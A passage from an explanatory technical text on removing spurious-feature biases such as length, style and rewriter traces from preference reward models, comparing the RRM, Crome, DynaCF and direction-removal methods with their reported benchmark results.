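| 100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | −1.95 |

Pairs that penalise the marker remove the bias towards it much sooner, but too many of them create a bias against it. The right number depends on the strength of the initial bias, and is zero if there was none. A developer can reduce the risk by measuring skew first and correcting only the features that the reward model overvalues. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned a model on length, jargon and vagueness together, the model improved on all three.

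The rewriting may create another shortcut. Every newly rewritten text in this design is a rejected response, so any trace of GPT-4o's rewriting predicts rejection. The RATE experiments showed that a rewriting model may correct typos without being asked. If GPT-4o did so here, clean spelling would become slightly more common in rejected responses, and the reward model could learn to penalise it.

This is an inference, since Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test for it. Their miscalibration test could not have revealed the problem, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each test pair, so its traces would largely cancel out. The stable RewardBench scores make a strong penalty unlikely but do not rule out a weak one. A simple precaution would be to have GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response too, without adding the feature.

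### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Tie training and penalties both require the developer to name the feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by moving existing responses between prompts. For each prompt, it randomly draws two preference pairs from other prompts, which gives two responses written for this prompt and four written for others. These six responses can form 15 pairs. One is the original, eight combine an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and six contain only off-topic responses.

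The labels follow from where the responses came from. With the egg question as the prompt and the late parcel as one of the others, some of the pairs would be:

| First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Boil it for ten minutes | Boil it for three minutes | First is better (original pair) |
| Boil it for ten minutes | An apology for the late parcel | First is better |
| Boil it for three minutes | An apology for the late parcel | First is better |
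| An apology for the late parcel | "These things happen" | Tie |

The apology was the chosen response in its original pair. If a reward model has learned to favour apologies whatever the question, training on the last three pairs discourages that preference.

Most of the added pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues score a random half of them with an ordinary reward model. They keep a pair only if the model's probability differs from the label by at least 0.2, where the label for a tie is 0.5. The pairs they kept expanded the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

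Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and picks one, from the open model Gemma-2-9b-it. Adding the pairs raised its average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose most on hard conversations, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that spurious features matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning didn't improve, but not why it fell.

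The effect on the policy was larger. In best-of-64 sampling, the average selected response shrank from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. For policies trained with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%.

To test the method on a known feature, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and to none of the rejected ones. They trained one reward model on these pairs alone and another with the RRM pairs added. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and counted how often the response each model selected contained it.

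If the phrase appears in 5% of responses, a reward model whose scores don't depend on it will select a response with the phrase 5% of the time. A model that always scores responses with the phrase higher will select one 34% of the time when choosing among 8 samples and 96% of the time when choosing among 64. The model trained with RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that the method can weaken the effect of a feature that nobody named when making the added pairs.

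The ties contributed little. Without them, the DPO policy's adjusted win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, while its overall score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44. Most of the benefit must have come from the pairs that compare an on-topic response with an off-topic one.

The filter probably explains why. Before filtering, the off-topic responses are a random sample of the same data, so on average they are as long as the on-topic ones. The filter then keeps the pairs on which the reward model is least confident. If the model scores longer responses higher, those will be the pairs with a short on-topic answer and a long off-topic one. The lengths in the final dataset fit this account. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen responses were the longer ones, but after augmentation the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones on average.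 Random mixing alone could dilute the original difference but not reverse it.

This lets RRM correct whatever the first reward model overvalues, without a list of features. It also makes the added pairs resemble those that penalise the marker, so they can overcorrect too. The policies' shorter responses are consistent with a length bias that has disappeared or become slightly negative.

RRM doesn't rewrite anything, so it can't introduce a rewriter's style. But it could introduce a different shortcut, because a reward model could often identify the on-topic response by counting the words each response shares with the prompt. The model might then favour answers that repeat the question. No published test of RRM appears to cover this.

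Some of RRM's labels are also wrong. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime, and the rejected response provides it. If RRM pairs that response with a refusal from another dangerous request, it labels the harmful response as preferred because it is on-topic, although the refusal would be the better answer. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable answers to their own prompts, which is reasonable for recipes but not for safety data. Accuracy on safety questions nevertheless rose from 78.5% to 83.9% in their experiment, but it fell from 77.5% to 74.7% when Srivastava and colleagues trained the same kind of model with RRM on a different dataset.

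### Improving or damaging one core feature at a time

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome, a method presented at ICLR 2026, to teach a reward model more directly what makes an answer good. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, first lists five core features for each question, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites rejected answers to improve one of these features and chosen answers to worsen one, changing as little else as possible. In each new pair, the better version is the chosen response.

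In one example, a user asks for a table with two possible causes of global warming, and the rejected answer names greenhouse gases and changes in land use. A version with improved accuracy adds that the gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation, and it becomes the chosen response to the same rejected answer. The improved version is also longer, so length, a spurious feature, changes along with accuracy, the core feature.

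Crome adds ties to counter such side effects. To make a tie, it takes two original or rewritten answers to the same question and places them under an unrelated question. For example, one tie puts two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century play, under a question about two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer addresses that question, so the reward model should score them equally, regardless of length or style.

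The rewrites and ties initially make the dataset about 21 times as large. After checks and a filter like the one in RRM, it is about 3.5 times its original size. The training loss combines the usual loss for preference pairs with the tie loss given earlier. (The formula in the paper has an extra minus sign before the tie loss, which would reward large gaps if a developer copied it literally.)

The baselines were an ordinary reward model and one trained with RRM. All three started from Gemma-2-9B-IT and used UltraFeedback, with these average accuracies on RewardBench:

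| Type of model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Crome's advantage over RRM was 5.3 points for the pairwise model but only 2.0 for the Bradley-Terry model. The first version of the paper by Srivastava and colleagues gives the maximum gain as 5.4 points, which matches a separate comparison of different ties. The gains were largest on safety questions, at 12.4 and 10.9 points for the two models. On hard conversations, Crome's Bradley-Terry model scored 3.3 points lower than RRM's.

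More data alone doesn't explain the gain, since RRM stayed at about 82.6% with 50% more examples. Crome also didn't simply copy Gemini's judgement, since Gemini scored 85.0% when it judged the RewardBench pairs itself, below the reward model trained on its rewrites. The choice of features mattered too. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers had the language model vary emojis, length, formatting, fluency and grammatical voice instead of core features.

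Crome's advantage over RRM was smaller with more carefully curated training data. On reWordBench, the benchmark of harmless changes to wording and format, Crome's pairwise model beat RRM's by about 8 points after training on UltraFeedback, but by only 1.9 points after training on 20,000 pairs from the better-curated Skywork data.

Crome also did well on a test of length bias, which used 1,105 RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the wrong one. The ordinary reward model ranked 65.3% of these correctly, RRM 68.6% and Crome 83.1%. But a reward model that preferred short answers would also score well here, and some of Crome's rewrites teach it that conciseness is a virtue. The test would be more informative with a matching set in which the correct response was longer. When the reward models were used to train policies with DPO, though, the responses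 from Crome's policy were only about 4% shorter than those from the ordinary model's. A strong preference for brevity would probably have shortened them more.

### Do ties under an unrelated question teach the right lesson?

In a linear model with one weight for each style feature, a tie under any question lowers the same weight. A neural network can learn a more complicated rule, in which style adds nothing to the score of an irrelevant answer but still raises the score of a relevant one. Srivastava and colleagues explain that their ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A numbered list could therefore still raise a relevant answer's score even when it makes the answer worse.

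Their comparison of several kinds of tie is the best available evidence on this. The table shows the pairwise model's advantage over RRM, in percentage points:

| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| The chosen answer and a rejected answer rewritten to match its content | 3.4 | 12.5 |
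| Unrelated-question and matched-content ties together | 4.6 | 11.3 |

Ties under unrelated questions helped most on RewardBench but slightly reduced the gain on reWordBench, which tests for spurious features more directly. Matching the content of two answers to the same question helped most on reWordBench. We would expect these results if the reward model mainly learned relevance from the ties.

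But matched-content ties depend on the rewrite making the answers equal. Srivastava and colleagues found by inspection that the match was imperfect, and they warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content. Ties under unrelated questions avoid that problem because they need no further rewriting, though they share RRM's difficulty with refusals.

### Traces on both sides of a pair

Crome's design gives some protection against a shortcut based on Gemini's style, because Gemini's rewrites include both improved answers, which win, and damaged answers, which lose. If 100 improved answers and 100 damaged ones carry the same trace of rewriting, answers with the trace win half of the 200 comparisons, and the reward model learns to give the trace no weight. In the pairs made by Bharadwaj and colleagues, answers with the trace would lose every time.

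The filter could upset this balance by removing more damaged answers than improved ones, if the damaged ones are easier for the ordinary reward model to detect. If 120 improved answers and 80 damaged ones remained, the answer with the trace would be preferred in 60% of the comparisons, enough to give the trace a weight of about 0.41.

Improving and damaging an answer may also leave different traces in the text. Gemini might add explanatory clauses whenever it improves accuracy, and irrelevant details, like the gas stove in the egg example, whenever it plants an error. The clauses would then predict that an answer is preferred and the details that it is rejected, even if the data had equal numbers of improved and damaged answers. The ties include rewritten answers, so they may reduce the weight the reward model gives these features, but they show those answers under unrelated questions.

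These risks are inferences from the design. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't perfectly isolate one feature, but they did not test whether their reward models had learned to recognise the rewriting. A developer could test this by asking Gemini to rewrite ordinary answers without changing their quality, then comparing the scores before and after. If the reward model had not learned this shortcut, the average score would stay the same unless the rewriting had affected quality.

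### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Another way to avoid a rewriter's traces is to keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. *DynaCF* uses fixed rules to remove surface features, such as formatting or template phrases, from each chosen response. The current reward model scores the edited version, and the pair counts less if the score gap changes a lot. Its weight in the training loss is

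max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the rejected response now scores higher. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. If removing bold type lowers the chosen response's score to 1.4, the gap changes by 0.6 and the pair counts 0.4 times as much as before. The edited text is never itself a chosen or rejected response, so the reward model gets no label from which to learn the editor's habits.

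In the 200-pair example, removing the marker from a chosen response changes the gap by exactly the marker's weight, w. Each of the 150 pairs that the marked response won then counts 1 − w times. The 50 that it lost still count fully, because their chosen responses have no marker to remove. The marker's weight settles at about 0.47, close to the result of adding 200 ties. It can't fall below zero, because the 150 pairs regain their full influence as w approaches zero.

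That protection depends on updating the scores during training. If a developer measured sensitivity once, with the biased model, each of the 150 pairs would keep the minimum weight of 0.1. Together they would count as 15 wins against 50 losses, and the marker's weight would fall to −1.20.

In the experiments, fixed scores lowered accuracy, possibly for a different reason. A 4-billion-parameter reward model reached an overall accuracy of 69.0% on RM-Bench with standard training, 66.4% with sensitivity scores computed once before training, and 73.1% with continually updated scores. *DynaCF* attributes the drop to computing the scores from an untrained reward model, which had not yet developed the shortcuts, so the scores could not identify the pairs that encouraged them.

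Most of the improvement came from the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on these rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, while accuracy on the easy comparisons barely changed. The gains on RewardBench were smaller, at 2.3 and 0.6 points. The method detects only features covered by its rules, and it doesn't edit the rejected response. It also discards some useful information, because a pair with elaborate formatting may still have a useful label.

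### Removing a direction from the reward model

A developer can also leave the training alone and correct the finished reward model. Fein and colleagues use the probes described earlier, each of which gives a direction, p, for a feature such as length. If h is the reward model's internal vector just before the score, they replace it with

h − (p · h)p

where p has length 1. This sets the vector's position along that direction to zero, so it can no longer affect the score.

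On the school mathematics problems, removing the length direction reduced both the older DeBERTa model's preference for long answers and the newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on answers of ordinary length. Removing a direction also avoids the kind of overcorrection that probably caused the newer models' penalty, because the developer doesn't have to guess how strong an opposing correction should be.

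After the correction, the reward models preferred direct answers on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had ranked wrongly. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* did not fall significantly. The probes came from small synthetic datasets but still reduced the biases on other data.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. If complete answers tend to be longer, part of the reward model's representation of completeness may lie along the length direction. Fein and colleagues reduce this risk by building the length probe from short and long answers that are all correct.

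Fein and colleagues suggest that the method works poorly for sycophancy and model style because these features are entangled with quality and with each other, so removing one direction may only redirect the bias. This limits its use for synthetic pairs, where the trace left by the model that wrote or rewrote the responses is often stylistic.
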